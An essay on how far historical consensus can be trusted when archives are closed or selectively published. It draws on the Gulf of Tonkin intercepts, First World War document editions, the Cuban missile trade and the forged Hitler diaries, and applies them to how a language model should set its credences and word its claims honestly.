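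Then Sharp saw the NSA's translation of an intercepted North Vietnamese message that appeared to report on the battle. It claimed that two American planes had been shot down and admitted the loss of two ships. Sharp told the Pentagon that the message "pins it down better than anything so far". Johnson announced air strikes on television late that evening. On 7 August, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. It allowed the president to take "all necessary measures" against aggression, and Johnson later cited it as his authority for escalating the war.

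### How doubt became the majority view

The journalist I. F. Stone was one of the first to question the official account in print. In *What Few Know About the Tonkin Bay Incidents*, published in his newsletter on 24 August, Stone (1964) accused the government and the press of keeping the full truth from the public. He was more cautious about the second attack than his present fame for having seen through it suggests. The historian Edwin Moïse, in *Vietnam War Bibliography*, describes him as willing to consider that Hanoi might be telling the truth when it called the attack an American fabrication. Hanoi's denial, like most official denials, was weak evidence.

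Stone was disputing an official account that most newspapers had accepted, not a consensus among historians, because no historian had yet studied the matter. Several officials had doubts but kept them to themselves. Hanyok quotes Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, as saying that his staff knew the Navy's information was "bum dope" but had orders to report it without comment. Hanyok is somewhat cautious about such recollections, since people may have remembered more skepticism than they felt. If they remembered correctly, the government was less unanimous than it appeared, like the geneticists who hid their disagreements about radiation.

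In December 1967, a former naval officer named John White wrote to a Connecticut newspaper that he had seen messages from the Maddox expressing doubt about the attack. He added that a sonar operator from the Maddox had told him there were no torpedoes. Years later, White worked out that the sonar operator had actually served on the Turner Joy. White was still right about the messages and almost certainly right about the torpedoes.

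The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the incident in February 1968. McNamara called the intelligence from intercepts "unimpeachable". He and the senators were working from an October 1964 NSA chronology that left out most of the evidence against an attack. Many senators were still skeptical afterward, but a Washington Post editorial said that the evidence for an attack "now seems indisputable". Herrick also told a reporter that the attack had been genuine.

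The secretary of defense, the commander at the scene and a leading newspaper all agreed that week. A model trained on the week's newspapers should still have given a tentative answer, because outsiders couldn't read the intercepts McNamara relied on, and White's letter had revealed that the ships themselves had sent messages expressing doubt.

Goulden published the first major critical study in 1969, and Eugene Windchy and Anthony Austin followed with detailed books in 1971. In 1972 the NSA's deputy director, Louis Tordella, conceded to a Senate aide that the crucial intercept might refer to the battle of 2 August. In the Navy's official history, published in 1986, Edward Marolda and Oscar Fitzgerald still called the evidence for the second attack conclusive. Hanyok writes that they joined parts of two intercepts that had no demonstrable connection.

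Nobody polled historians on whether the attack happened, so any date for when most of them came to doubt it is an estimate. Hanyok wrote in 2001 that the public literature had been "overwhelmingly skeptical" for years. Most people who had studied the incident closely probably doubted the attack by the early 1970s. For the historical profession as a whole, 1996 is a safer date because Moïse published his book on the incident that year.

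In the revised edition of *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, Moïse (2019) concludes that there was no attack and that the original report was "a genuine mistake". His 1996 edition was the first study to use both government records and interviews with many participants, where earlier authors had relied on one or the other. He also used Vietnamese sources and the interrogations of torpedo boat crewmen whom the Americans had captured in 1966. To explain why so many sailors were wrong, he notes that the real battle two days earlier had led them to expect another one, and that weather, birds or American aircraft could have produced false radar images.

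Moïse also made claims that evidence still closed to him could have refuted. The NSA had given him a few heavily censored intercepts. He noticed that the supposed battle report resembled shorter messages from a listening post in the Philippines, and he argued that a Vietnamese phrase about losing two comrades could hardly mean two ships. The fuller versions that the NSA released in 2005 supported him on both points. The Navy's Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2019) calls his book the definitive history of the incident.

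### Reading the intercepts again

Hanyok had access to far more of the closed evidence. Besides notes and interviews, he found 122 relevant reports and translations based on intercepts from 2 to 4 August, whereas the NSA had based its official version on fifteen reports and translations.

He started with the warning from Phu Bai. The intercepted message told three North Vietnamese boats to get ready for "military operations", but it named no target, and the Americans had caught only the first part. The Vietnamese phrase, *hanh quan*, can also mean a long march or, at sea, a voyage. San Miguel, the listening post in the Philippines, translated the same message as an instruction about refueling a damaged torpedo boat, but gave its report a lower priority, so it came out about two hours after the shooting stopped. At almost the same moment the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai itself reported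 that the two torpedo boats damaged on 2 August were under tow.

In its next summary, the NSA admitted that the boats named in the warning were apparently not involved, and suggested that others had come from a base farther south. Hanyok found no intercept to support this. The boats known to be based there carried no torpedoes, and he calculates that they would have needed to go 58 percent faster than their top speed to reach the place where the Maddox made its first detection.

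He next points out that during the supposed battle on 4 August, the Americans intercepted none of the kinds of communications they had picked up on 2 August: reports tracking the Maddox, orders from the shore and conversations between the boats. They detected no North Vietnamese radar either, though boats would have needed it to find two ships more than 100 miles out on a stormy night. North Vietnam's last accurate position for the destroyers was almost five hours old.

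That left the message that had convinced Sharp. Hanyok found that San Miguel had intercepted two messages a few minutes apart, and that the NSA had apparently merged them into this one.

| | What it reported | What Hanyok thinks it was about |
|---|---|---|
| First message, as San Miguel translated it | Shots at two planes, with at least one damaged, and the sacrifice of "two comrades" | The battle of 2 August |
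| Second message, as San Miguel translated it | Enemy aircraft falling into the sea, and perhaps a damaged ship | Flares, shells and gun flashes that observers saw from far away on 4 August |
| The NSA's combined translation | Two planes shot down, and the sacrifice of "two ships" | An account of a battle that never took place |

The second message had its own file number, so Hanyok could be sure it wasn't part of the first. The first message was also too early to be a report on the battle. A North Vietnamese radio operator logged it barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire. It seems to have come from headquarters in Haiphong, which must have received the news from someone else, so the original report was probably made before the shooting or just as it began. The NSA's translation omitted these times and reached officials about two and a half hours after the engagement ended, just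 when they were looking for confirmation.

Hanyok couldn't explain how "comrades" became "ships". The original Vietnamese text is missing from the NSA's archives, and so is a translation by San Miguel that might have helped.

Finally, he counted 59 reports and translations from the agency's intercepts that bore on the supposed attack. The October 1964 chronology used only the six that could suggest aggressive plans. It left out the other 53, or nearly 90 percent, including those about the towing and those showing that North Vietnam had lost track of the destroyers.

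An earlier summary had cited the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy" as confirmation of the attack. Hanyok traced it to a message, sent after the engagement had ended, with instructions for what a boat should do *when* it met the enemy. He also found a North Vietnamese review of the recent fighting, intercepted on 6 August, that no official evaluation had used. It described the events of 2 and 5 August but mentioned none on the 4th.

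Hanyok concluded that no attack had taken place and that people at the NSA had presented their intelligence in a way that kept the full story from the administration. He called the later summaries "deliberately skewed", but found no forged evidence, no agency-wide conspiracy and no sign that the White House had dictated the result. He thought the people involved believed in the attack and explained away whatever didn't fit. The Naval Institute article says he found that some intercepts were "falsified", which he specifically denied. A model that learned about his study only from accounts like this one would have learned an overstated version of his findings.

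### The release and the dispute inside the NSA

Hanyok's study appeared in early 2001 in *Cryptologic Quarterly*, the NSA's classified journal, so the public couldn't read it. Prados (2004), in *The Gulf of Tonkin Incident, 40 Years Later*, argued from the few intercepts then available that they proved only the battle of 2 August. In April of that year, a researcher named Matthew Aid asked the NSA to release the study. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) describes what followed. (The Archive is an independent research group and has no connection with the NSA.)

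When Aid learned that senior NSA officials were trying to block the release, he went to The New York Times, which reported in October 2005 that officials feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence used to justify the Iraq war. A few weeks later, the agency released the study with more than 140 other documents. By then, historians had been right about the attack for decades. The release gave them a better explanation of the government's mistake but did not change their main conclusion.

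The NSA's second release, in May 2006, included a rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), by Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy and records. Giles accepted that there had been no attack, a concession that carries more weight because he was defending the agency. He objected that a lack of intercepted signals couldn't prove this on its own. That is correct, but silence can still be strong evidence, as it was when the Polish prisoners' letters stopped. If a real attack had a 1 in 20 chance of producing no intercepted signals, the silence would be about 20 times as likely without an attack as with one. The pilots' reports and the false sonar readings also count against an attack.

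Giles's main purpose was to deny that anyone had skewed or withheld intelligence. He argued that the NSA had sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others as they came in, and that the October chronology was an internal history. President Johnson had heard about the uncertainty over "comrades" and "ships". As for the missing text, the agency routinely destroyed raw intercepts. Giles also quoted McNamara's statement to the Senate that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor" in the air strikes.

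Hanyok (2006) answered Giles point by point in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*. He objected that Giles had cited no sources, so readers could not easily check the claims. In the Senate transcript, he found that the words attributed to McNamara came from a friendly senator, Stuart Symington, and that McNamara had agreed with them. The missing papers were finished reports and their attachments, which the NSA normally kept, rather than raw intercepts. A memorandum from August 1964 also showed that the chronology was meant to be a joint review with the Defense Intelligence Agency.

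Hanyok was right that the intercepts influenced the strikes, as Sharp's phone call shows. But a chronology finished in October could not have misled anyone in August, and Johnson's memoirs support Giles on one point by mentioning that "two comrades" might mean two men. Hanyok replied that Johnson's experts had misinformed him, because the Vietnamese word for "comrade" can't mean a boat. So Johnson did hear of the uncertainty, but he was given a bad explanation for it.

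It is harder to establish whether anyone meant to mislead. If someone had picked six of the 59 reports at random, the chance of getting exactly the six that suggested aggression would have been about 1 in 45 million, so the selection was not due to chance. But a sincere officer who was certain of the attack and looked for documents about it could easily have picked the same six, so the selection is weak evidence of deceit.

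The missing papers and the rewritten sentence about Khoai look worse, since believing in the attack doesn't explain either. But the linguists were inexperienced and working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and Moïse notes that the Americans hadn't been listening to North Vietnam's navy long enough to understand it well. Hanyok thinks fatigue can't explain summaries that stayed one-sided for weeks. In 2006 he called the attempt to make the intelligence fit "most likely deliberate". That judgment is reasonable but far less certain than his finding that there was no attack. A model should not give both claims the same credence because they come from the same study.

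The claim that the administration invented the attack is weaker still. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Gulf of Tonkin Incident* notes that many people have called the incident a deliberate "false flag". But almost everyone on the two destroyers believed at the time that they were under attack, and officials in Washington spent the afternoon asking whether the attack was real. The report was certainly useful to Johnson, whose aides had drafted a similar resolution in June, but that does not mean he invented it.

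In September 1964, two other destroyers in the gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts, and searchers found no wreckage. Johnson ordered no strikes that time. The episode supports Moïse's explanation because it shows sailors in those waters could mistake false radar images for an attack. It fits less well with the idea that the White House was staging attacks to justify a response.

Today only a minority believe the attack happened. Admiral Lloyd Vasey, who was chief of staff to the commander of the Seventh Fleet in 1964, argued that it did in Proceedings (2010), the Naval Institute's magazine. He recalled a petty officer with 15 years on destroyers who swore that he saw a torpedo's wake. Vasey had access to witnesses, but Moïse finds his use of the evidence very selective. Vasey and some of the Turner Joy's crew have also suggested that the boats were Chinese. That would explain why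 North Vietnam's radios were silent, but not why the pilots, who could clearly see the destroyers' wakes, saw no others.

### Stone on Korea and on Tonkin

The National Security Archive credits Hanyok's research with confirming Stone's early insight. But Stone had also attacked an official account twelve years earlier, and was wrong. In *The Hidden History of the Korean War* (1952), he put much of the blame for the war on South Korea, suggesting that its government had provoked the invasion and that important Americans had seen it coming and kept quiet. Soviet files later showed that Kim Il Sung had planned the attack and Stalin had approved it.

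Stone used much the same method both times. He had no secret files, so he read official statements and newspapers closely for inconsistencies. *Gulf of Tonkin*, from the admiring website All Governments Lie, describes this method. If two official statements contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. He needed little more than that to support his claim in August 1964 that the public hadn't heard the whole truth and that the second attack might not have happened.

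His claim about Korea needed much more evidence. Contradictions between officials in Washington and Tokyo couldn't show who had started a war on the 38th parallel, because officials also contradict one another after a genuine surprise. There was good evidence against him even in 1952. North Korean troops had taken Seoul within three days, which is hard to do without preparing an offensive. He was right about South Korea's ambitions and the earlier border fighting, but both would have existed whichever side invaded.

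Stone was less reliable about Korea than about Tonkin, so judging him by one would have misled readers about the other. His record is useful mainly to people who know his conclusion but not his reasons. Once they can read his argument and check his quotations, the argument should count for much more than his record. Readers of White's letter, however, had to take his word for what he had seen, so his honesty and memory mattered a great deal until the Navy's messages became public.

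A model may be more likely than a careful reader to give Stone's theory about Korea more credence than the evidence allows. Its training text probably contains more praise of Stone for Tonkin than criticism of him for Korea, since people like to retell the story of a lone journalist who was right. The model may learn from this that Stone is reliable. It could avoid the mistake by checking, for each claim, what Stone had read and whether he would have found the same contradictions if the official account had been true.

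## Evidence known to exist but still closed

Before 2005, people who studied the Gulf of Tonkin incident knew that the NSA held intercepts they couldn't read in full. Historians of many other events are still in that position. The main argument against models deferring to them is that archives have overturned accepted accounts before and important archives are still closed, so today's consensus is unreliable.

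Important archives are still closed, including North Korea's. About fifty years after the Cuban missile crisis, the National Security Archive complained that significant parts of the record were still secret. Kent (1994), in *Editing Diplomatic Documents*, describes an order by President Reagan that let officials withhold some intelligence files for up to 75 years. It is less clear how often archives have overturned what historians believed, as opposed to what governments said.

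### The origins of the First World War

Historians who were free to publish changed their minds about the First World War after closed files became available. In Article 231 of the 1919 peace treaty, Germany accepted that it and its allies were responsible for the losses the war had caused. American negotiators wanted the clause as a legal basis for reparations, but the German foreign minister denounced it as an insult to national honor. *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (Mulligan, 2016) reports that the German Foreign Office set up a special section to attack the clause and paid for journals and lecture tours.

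It also sponsored *Die Grosse Politik*, forty volumes of prewar diplomatic documents that appeared between 1922 and 1927. Three respected scholars edited the volumes, and the government promised that nobody was censoring them. Other scholars couldn't check, because the ministry turned them away or showed them only less sensitive files. The British and French collections came out later, so for several years the German volumes were the only authoritative source. Kent writes that a generation of diplomatic historians based their work on them.

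The collection influenced historians even where its documents were accurate. The documents begin in the 1870s, and Mulligan points out that this starting date shifted attention from the summer of 1914 to decades of rivalry, which made the war look like the product of a flawed international system. Mombauer recounts in *Guilt or Responsibility?* that by the 1930s a conciliatory consensus blamed impersonal forces rather than German leaders. The consensus was never complete. The French historian Pierre Renouvin, who had lost an arm in the war, held the leaders in Berlin and Vienna primarily responsible.

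After the Allies captured the German Foreign Ministry's archives in 1945, historians could eventually compare the originals with the printed versions. The editors had left out several of Kaiser Wilhelm II's damaging marginal notes. One editor, Johannes Lepsius, had sent proofs of the first two volumes to the ministry so that officials could remove anything politically sensitive. Another, Friedrich Thimme, admitted in a private letter that he was cutting part of a document purely because of current politics. The historian Holger Herwig called such behavior "patriotic self-censorship" in the subtitle of his essay *Clio Deceived*. According to Military Wiki, which cites Herwig, a German diplomat had gone through the archives as early as 1919 to suppress incriminating papers.

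In the 1960s, the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders had planned the First World War as a war of aggression. Few colleagues accepted his whole thesis, but by the 1980s most agreed that Germany bore more responsibility for the war than the other great powers. Kent thinks Fischer could not have written his books without the original files, but other things helped him too. Mulligan notes that his thesis hardly surprised historians outside West Germany; the Second World War had already led some of them, such as A. J. P. Taylor, to blame German leaders for the first.

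Opinion then shifted again, though no great release of files prompted the change. Christopher Clark in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) and Thomas Otte in *July Crisis* (2014) disagree about a good deal, including whether Britain's foreign secretary did his best to keep the peace, but both argue that no single country bears most of the responsibility. Clark asked how the war came about rather than why, which moved attention from what each government intended to how their decisions combined.

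Mulligan writes that every consensus on the origins of the First World War has proved "fragile and short-lived". A model trained in 1935 would probably have generated answers blaming the international system. Answers from one trained in 1985 would probably have blamed mainly Germany, and by 2015 they would probably have blamed several governments. Newly opened archives explain much of the shift toward blaming Germany but very little of the later shift toward shared blame.

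### The secret missile trade

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first offered to remove them if the Americans promised not to invade the island. The next day he also demanded that American Jupiter missiles leave Turkey. President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove the Jupiters, but according to the official account, he rejected that demand and Khrushchev settled for the promise not to invade.

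President Kennedy took care to hide his deal with the Soviets. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* quotes him telling former president Truman, "We rejected that." He and his brother Robert, the attorney general, also decided to leave no paper trail, and Robert told the Soviet ambassador that letters about it would not be helpful. Archives hold only what somebody recorded, so opening them might never have exposed the deal if both brothers had been more careful.

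That December, two journalists close to Kennedy published an article claiming that only Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had wanted to trade missiles. According to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022), the article quoted an unnamed official as saying "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the appeasement of Hitler in 1938. Letters described in Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) implicate Kennedy himself as the author of this attack on Stevenson for favoring a trade that Kennedy had just made.

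Most of the early histories came from the same circle. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* lists long books by two of Kennedy's aides, Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger; a journalist's popular history based on interviews with insiders; and Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, which Sorensen heavily edited. Disagreements between these accounts made them look independent. According to History News Network, Schlesinger credited Robert with the idea of answering only Khrushchev's first letter, while Sorensen had credited the president. But that reply was only part of the settlement.

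Documents released since the 1980s have corrected the story of the Cuban missile crisis, but the earlier version had already done some harm. Officials drew on it when they escalated the war in Vietnam. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024) calls the crisis the most cited, and most miscited, historical analogy in later American policymaking.

### How often do archives overturn historians?

| Case | Account that fell | Who held it | Historians free to publish, before the files opened |
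|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War | Kim may have acted without Moscow | A growing group of historians | Divided |
| Katyn | The Germans shot the prisoners | The Soviet government | Mostly right |
| Gulf of Tonkin | North Vietnam attacked on 4 August | The American government | Mostly right |
| First World War | German leaders were no more to blame than others | The German government and many historians | Mostly relying on documents that German officials had helped select |
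| Cuban missile crisis | Kennedy refused to trade missiles | The American government | Mostly relying on insiders |

In four of the five cases, a government had promoted the account that was later overturned. The exception is the Korean War, where the files also refuted North Korea's official account and much of Truman's. These cases are good evidence against trusting governments about their own conduct, but much weaker evidence against trusting historians, who had mostly reached the right conclusion about Katyn and Tonkin without the secret files.

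Historians were wrong about the First World War and probably about Cuba, but in both cases they relied on sources that a government with a stake in the matter had shaped. The entry for the First World War is also debatable, because the view that responsibility for the war was shared has since returned to favor. Historians returned to that view without needing *Die Grosse Politik*, which they still do not trust.

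Five cases can't show how often archives overturn historians, because people remember these cases for being surprising. Suppose that historians agree on 1,000 claims and that archives later overturn 20 of them and confirm the rest. If writers retell half of the reversals but only one in a hundred of the confirmations, readers will see 10 reversals and about 10 confirmations. Readers, and language models that learn from the same retellings, could easily conclude that archives overturn half of what historians believe, when the true figure is 2 percent.

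There is also a bias in the other direction, since some false accounts survive because the files that would refute them are still closed or were burned. To measure the rate at which newly opened files overturn a consensus, researchers would have to list claims that historians agreed on at some past date, without choosing them for what happened later, and then check whether each one held up when the files opened. Mulligan follows a single debate and Kent covers a few published collections, so neither provides such a rate.

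A single figure would also hide large differences between kinds of claim. In these five cases, historians who were free to publish were seldom wrong about what armies and ships had done. They were wrong more often about who had approved, promised or wanted something, where the decisive evidence may be in a single closed file.

### What a closed file should do to a belief

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues that knowing about evidence you lack can make a belief unreasonable, even when everything you have read supports it. In one example from this debate, a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner persuades a reader, who then hears that the linguist Noam Chomsky has attacked Skinner's theory and convinced some experts. She doesn't know what Chomsky's criticisms are, but it seems wrong for her to ignore the news.

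Ballantyne asks whether a person's evidence is a fair sample of all the evidence. Milburn's *Unpossessed evidence* quotes a definition under which a sample is fair if every possible sample of that size was equally likely to be drawn. Historical records almost never meet this standard. Officials burn some papers, armies capture others, and families keep the letters that flatter them. If reasonable belief required a fair sample, historians could reasonably believe very little about the past.

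An unfair sample can still be useful to people who know how it came about. Weathersby knew why the captured North Korean papers contained nothing about planning the invasion, so she drew no conclusion from the gap. Skinner's reader knows that experts read the criticisms and changed their minds, which suggests that the evidence she is missing counts against Skinner. There is normally no such clue when no outsider has read a closed file.

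Some philosophers think that missing evidence threatens knowledge more than it threatens reasonable belief. Gilbert Harman imagined someone who reads a true report of a leader's assassination, unaware that everyone around her has since read false denials. Harman thought she doesn't know that the leader is dead, because she missed the denials only by luck. Goldberg argues in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* that using such cases to show that her belief is unjustified goes beyond what Harman meant.

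A model has to decide how high its credence should be, whether or not the result counts as knowledge. Here the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed, is more helpful. As Briggs puts it in *Distorted Reflection*, a person's current credence in a claim should equal the credence they expect to have in the future. "Expect" means an average, weighted by how likely each outcome is. *Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) gives a formula, which in simplified notation is

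c(X) = Σ c(E) × c(X after learning E).

Here c(X) is the person's current credence in claim X, and the sum runs over everything, E, that they might learn. The rule is fairly intuitive. If their credence is 0.5 but every credence they might end up with is closer to 0.3 than to 0.5, they would do better to move to 0.3 now.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 that a minister ordered a massacre, and the cabinet's minutes are closed until 2050. If he gave the order, there is a 0.7 chance that the minutes will confirm it. If he didn't, there is a 0.1 chance that they will appear to, perhaps because a colleague falsely blamed him. The overall chance that the minutes will appear to confirm the order is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.58. The model's credence should rise to about 0.97 (0.56 ÷ 0.58) if they do and fall to about 0.57 (0.24 ÷ 0.42) if they don't.

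| What the minutes show | Chance | Credence afterward | Chance × credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| They confirm the order | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| They don't confirm it | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Average | | | 0.80 |

So a 42 percent chance that the minutes will lower the model's credence is no reason to lower it today, because a larger chance of a smaller rise balances the possible fall. Even if the minutes did lower its credence, the claim would still be more likely than not.

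The principle also limits how sure a model can be. If it assigns a 10 percent chance to new files lowering its credence to 0.05, its current credence can't be higher than about 0.905, even if it would become certain in every other case. A credence of 0.99 is therefore inconsistent with expecting one such claim in ten to fall that far, while a credence of 0.80 already leaves room for a chance of up to about 21 percent. The argument from past reversals is right that a measured rate of reversals could show that a model is overconfident, but closed files are a reason to lower its credence only if it has not already taken them into account.

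Closed records are easy to overlook when judging how certain a conclusion is. A historian in 1985 who felt sure that Kim Il Sung had acted alone in invading South Korea, because no document showed Moscow's approval, would have ignored the fact that Moscow's documents were closed. A model can make the same mistake by learning a book's firm conclusion but not the preface's warning about missing sources.

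Even when a closed file justifies lower credence in the consensus, it does not support any particular alternative. If the model lowers its credence in the minister's guilt from 0.95 to 0.80, it must divide the 0.15 among all the other possibilities. A general may have acted alone, the king may have given the order, or the truth may be something nobody has thought of. Someone who says "the minutes are secret, so it was the king" needs separate evidence against the king.

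The reflection principle has exceptions. Critics compared van Fraassen's reasoner to Ulysses, who knew the Sirens' song would make him lose his judgment, and van Fraassen (1995) returned to the principle partly to answer them. Ulysses shouldn't adopt in advance the beliefs he expects to have while he listens. The same is true of a citizen who expects censorship to tighten, or a model whose next training run will include a lot of propaganda. Spohn (2023) states the rule conditionally in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*. If you suppose that your later credence will be 0.97, your credence on that supposition should be 0.97 too. That makes sense only if you trust your later self to interpret the new evidence properly, which is harder when someone has picked or forged it.

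### When governments choose what to open

A government's decision to keep a file closed can itself be evidence of what the file contains. Suppose the government would keep the file closed with a probability of 0.95 if it were incriminating and 0.8 if it were harmless. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so a credence of 0.5 in the government's guilt should rise only to 0.54. If the government has opened every other file from that year, the probability that it would withhold a harmless one may be nearer 0.2. The ratio is then 4.75, and the credence should rise from 0.5 to 0.83.

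The lower ratio is usually closer to the truth, because governments often withhold harmless files. Kent's history of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's series of diplomatic documents, gives many mundane reasons for delay. The series was short of money, and many offices and foreign governments had to approve documents. A newspaper columnist reported that some officials thought diplomacy was none of the public's business, while others cited the workload to get bigger budgets.

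Selective publication is a greater danger. In the minister example, the government might have ten files instead of one set of minutes, each with a 0.7 chance of supporting the claim if it is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false, independently of the others. If a researcher opened one at random and it supported the claim, the model's credence should rise from 0.80 to 0.97. But if the government searched all ten for a file that blamed the minister, the same document should raise it only to 0.86, because the government would find at least one such file 65 percent of the time even if he were innocent. With a hundred files to choose from, the credence should stay at about 0.80, so the size of *Die Grosse Politik* was no reason to trust it.

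The documents a government withholds can matter more than those it publishes. In 1989 the State Department published a volume on Iran that covered 1953, when the CIA helped overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. Officials had deleted so much about the operation that Warren Cohen, who chaired the series' advisory committee, called the volume "a fraud" and resigned soon afterward. Yet Kermit Roosevelt, one of the operation's leaders, had described it in a memoir ten years earlier, with the CIA's permission. A model that always preferred official documents to memoirs would have given a less accurate account of the coup.

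The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield warned in 1949 that governments give historians "the key to all the drawers but one" and insist that the last contains nothing important. Salmon's *The Control of the Past* (2021) prints the replies Butterfield received from official historians. W. N. Medlicott, who was writing the official history of Britain's economic warfare, said he had seen everything, including Cabinet minutes, and could fetch files himself. E. L. Woodward, an editor of British diplomatic documents, said that the archives would all open one day and expose any omissions, and that he didn't want to be remembered as "a faker of history".

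Woodward's point is a good reason to trust editors who expect outsiders to check their work. The editors of *Die Grosse Politik* may not have worried much about such checks, since nobody could have foreseen that foreign armies would carry off the originals. Butterfield conceded that Woodward was honest, but replied that any scoundrel could ask readers to take his word for what was in the files.

Competing selections of documents can partly correct each other. In the 1920s, the Soviet government published Russian diplomatic documents to embarrass all the great powers, Tsarist Russia included, while the British and German governments published their own. Historians could then compare several accounts of the same conversation. Matching accounts of a meeting from two governments with opposite interests are much better evidence than many more volumes from one of them.

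### A forged archive

New documents can also be fakes. In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had found sixty handwritten volumes of Hitler's diaries. According to DW's *How a German magazine fell for fake Hitler diaries* (2023), *Stern* declared that much of the history of the Third Reich would have to be rewritten. Police handwriting examiners had concluded that papers from the same source appeared to be Hitler's, and an American and a Swiss expert had agreed.

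Many historians were immediately skeptical of the diaries because of what they already knew about Hitler. Time's *Hitler's Forged Diaries* lists their reasons: Hitler disliked writing and dictated to secretaries, his aides had never mentioned a diary, and his right hand trembled more and more. Joachim Fest and Eberhard Jäckel suspected that the diaries belonged to a collection of fakes that someone had offered them four years earlier. But Stern relied heavily on the reputation of Hugh Trevor-Roper, a well-known historian of Hitler's last days, who wavered in public.

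Josef Henke, an archivist at West Germany's Federal Archives, describes his examination of the diaries' contents in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries*. The entries contained almost nothing that a newspaper reader of the time wouldn't have known. The forger, Konrad Kujau, had copied from the Nazi party newspaper and from a postwar collection of Hitler's speeches, repeating their mistakes and adding his own. In 1937 Hitler had congratulated a general on fifty years in the army, but in the diary the general congratulates Hitler, who was 48 and too young to have served that long. Tests showed that the paper, ink and binding came from a later period. The Federal Archives announced on 6 May that the diaries were forgeries, eleven days after *Stern* presented them to the press.

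A model that searched the news during those eleven days could have found a new primary source, three favorable handwriting opinions and a famous historian's endorsement. It should still have kept most of its confidence in the existing history, because many independent records supported that history, while the case for the diaries depended on one reporter's story. The diaries' secret origin was no reason to believe them. A real diary would probably have contained private facts that matched records the public had never seen. Khrushchev's memoir supported Shtykov's report on the invasion of South Korea in this way.

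### Spotting a fragile consensus in advance

People could have noticed at the time many of the problems that led to past errors, so a model does not have to respond by lowering its confidence in everything. By the late 1920s, it was public knowledge that Germany wanted to overturn Article 231 and that its Foreign Ministry controlled the originals behind *Die Grosse Politik*. The French already considered the series propaganda. Harold Temperley, who edited the British documents, wrote of his own work that "We cannot, of course, tell the whole truth."

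A reader in 1970 also had clues about Cuba. The main books came from Kennedy's family, his aides and journalists who had interviewed them. Khrushchev had publicly asked the US to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and they were gone within months of the crisis. These clues made the claim that Kennedy refused to trade doubtful, though they didn't prove there had been a deal. The claim that Soviet missiles had been in Cuba was far more secure, because it didn't depend on those books.

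The most useful warning signs concern the link between a claim and its evidence. A closed file matters most when it records the decision historians are trying to explain. It also matters who selected the open documents, what they stood to gain, and whether the published accounts all trace back to a few people. Mulligan adds political pressure and funding to these warning signs. For example, the British historian William Dawson switched from blaming Prussian militarism for the war to blaming the international system, with funding from the German Foreign Office.

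These signs are easier to see in hindsight, and they produce false alarms. The Western consensus on Katyn had several of them, including closed Soviet files and investigators who needed votes. It was still right, because its best evidence, such as the missing letters, did not depend on those investigators. The signs would also have given little warning of the changes Clark and Otte made, because those came more from new questions than from hidden files.

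A model can find a weakness in the evidence without learning what to believe instead. Someone who distrusted the edited documents in *Die Grosse Politik* in 1930 could have agreed with Renouvin, who mainly blamed Berlin and Vienna, or with the writers who blamed Paris and St. Petersburg. It would have been sensible to have less confidence in claims about German intentions that depended on those documents, but not to doubt the date of Russia's mobilization.

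## Believing, asserting and reporting: what a model should say

A reader in 1930 who distrusted *Die Grosse Politik* could stay undecided about German intentions and keep quiet, but a language model has to answer when somebody asks. Even a sensible credence doesn't determine how the model should word its answer.

One can hold a credence, such as 0.8, without saying anything. Asserting a claim means stating it as true in one's own voice, as in "North Vietnam did not attack on 4 August." Reporting a view means saying who holds it, as in "Secretary McNamara considers the intercepts unimpeachable."

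A model can defer in one of these acts without deferring in the others. In February 1968, a model could have reported McNamara's view accurately, kept its credence in the second attack near 0.5, and asserted only that the two destroyers had opened fire. A speaker can also defer in assertion alone. Jennifer Lackey, the philosopher who defended copied opinions against Goldman, imagines a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that humans evolved from an earlier species. The teacher knows the scientific evidence supports this, but her faith stops her from believing it. Lackey thinks the teacher is right to teach it.

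Anthropic would not want its model Claude to do what this teacher does. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's description of how Claude should behave, requires Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes. The teacher could follow that rule by reporting that biologists have concluded that humans evolved. She would not be claiming a belief she lacks, and her pupils would learn nearly as much.

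A model that reports what historians think is still asserting something, though about people instead of events. "Most historians think Kim Il Sung acted alone" would have been false in 1985 even if Kim had acted alone. A model therefore needs separate credences for a claim and for how many historians accept it.

An accurate report can also mislead. If someone asks who shot the Polish officers at Katyn, "A Soviet commission concluded that the Germans did" is true but falsely suggests that the Germans were responsible. Anthropic's rules count technically true statements and selective emphasis as possible forms of deception. The same sentence would be fine if the person had asked what the Soviet government told the world in 1944. Similarly, Anthropic lets Claude explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because everyone understands that the question is about the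 card's meaning within tarot.

### Replacing one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski defends an unusually strong form of deference. She argues that if someone is more likely than I am to get a question right, the fact that they hold a belief should replace my own reasons on the matter, rather than be weighed alongside them. She adapts the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that a legitimate authority's orders replace a citizen's own reasons for acting.

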